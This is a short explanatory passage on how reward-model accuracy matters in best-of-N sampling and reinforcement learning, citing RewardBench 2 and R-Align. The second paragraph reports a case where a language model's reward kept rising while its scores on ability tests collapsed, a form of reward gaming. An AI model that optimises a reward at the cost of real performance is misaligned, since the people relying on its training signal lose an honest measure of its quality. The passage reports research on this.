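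How much accuracy matters depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The result depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfect ranking is always best. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores predicted performance in best-of-N sampling well. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

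*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy by using each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both cases. The language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions when trained with one reward model, but its average score on those tests collapsed with the other.
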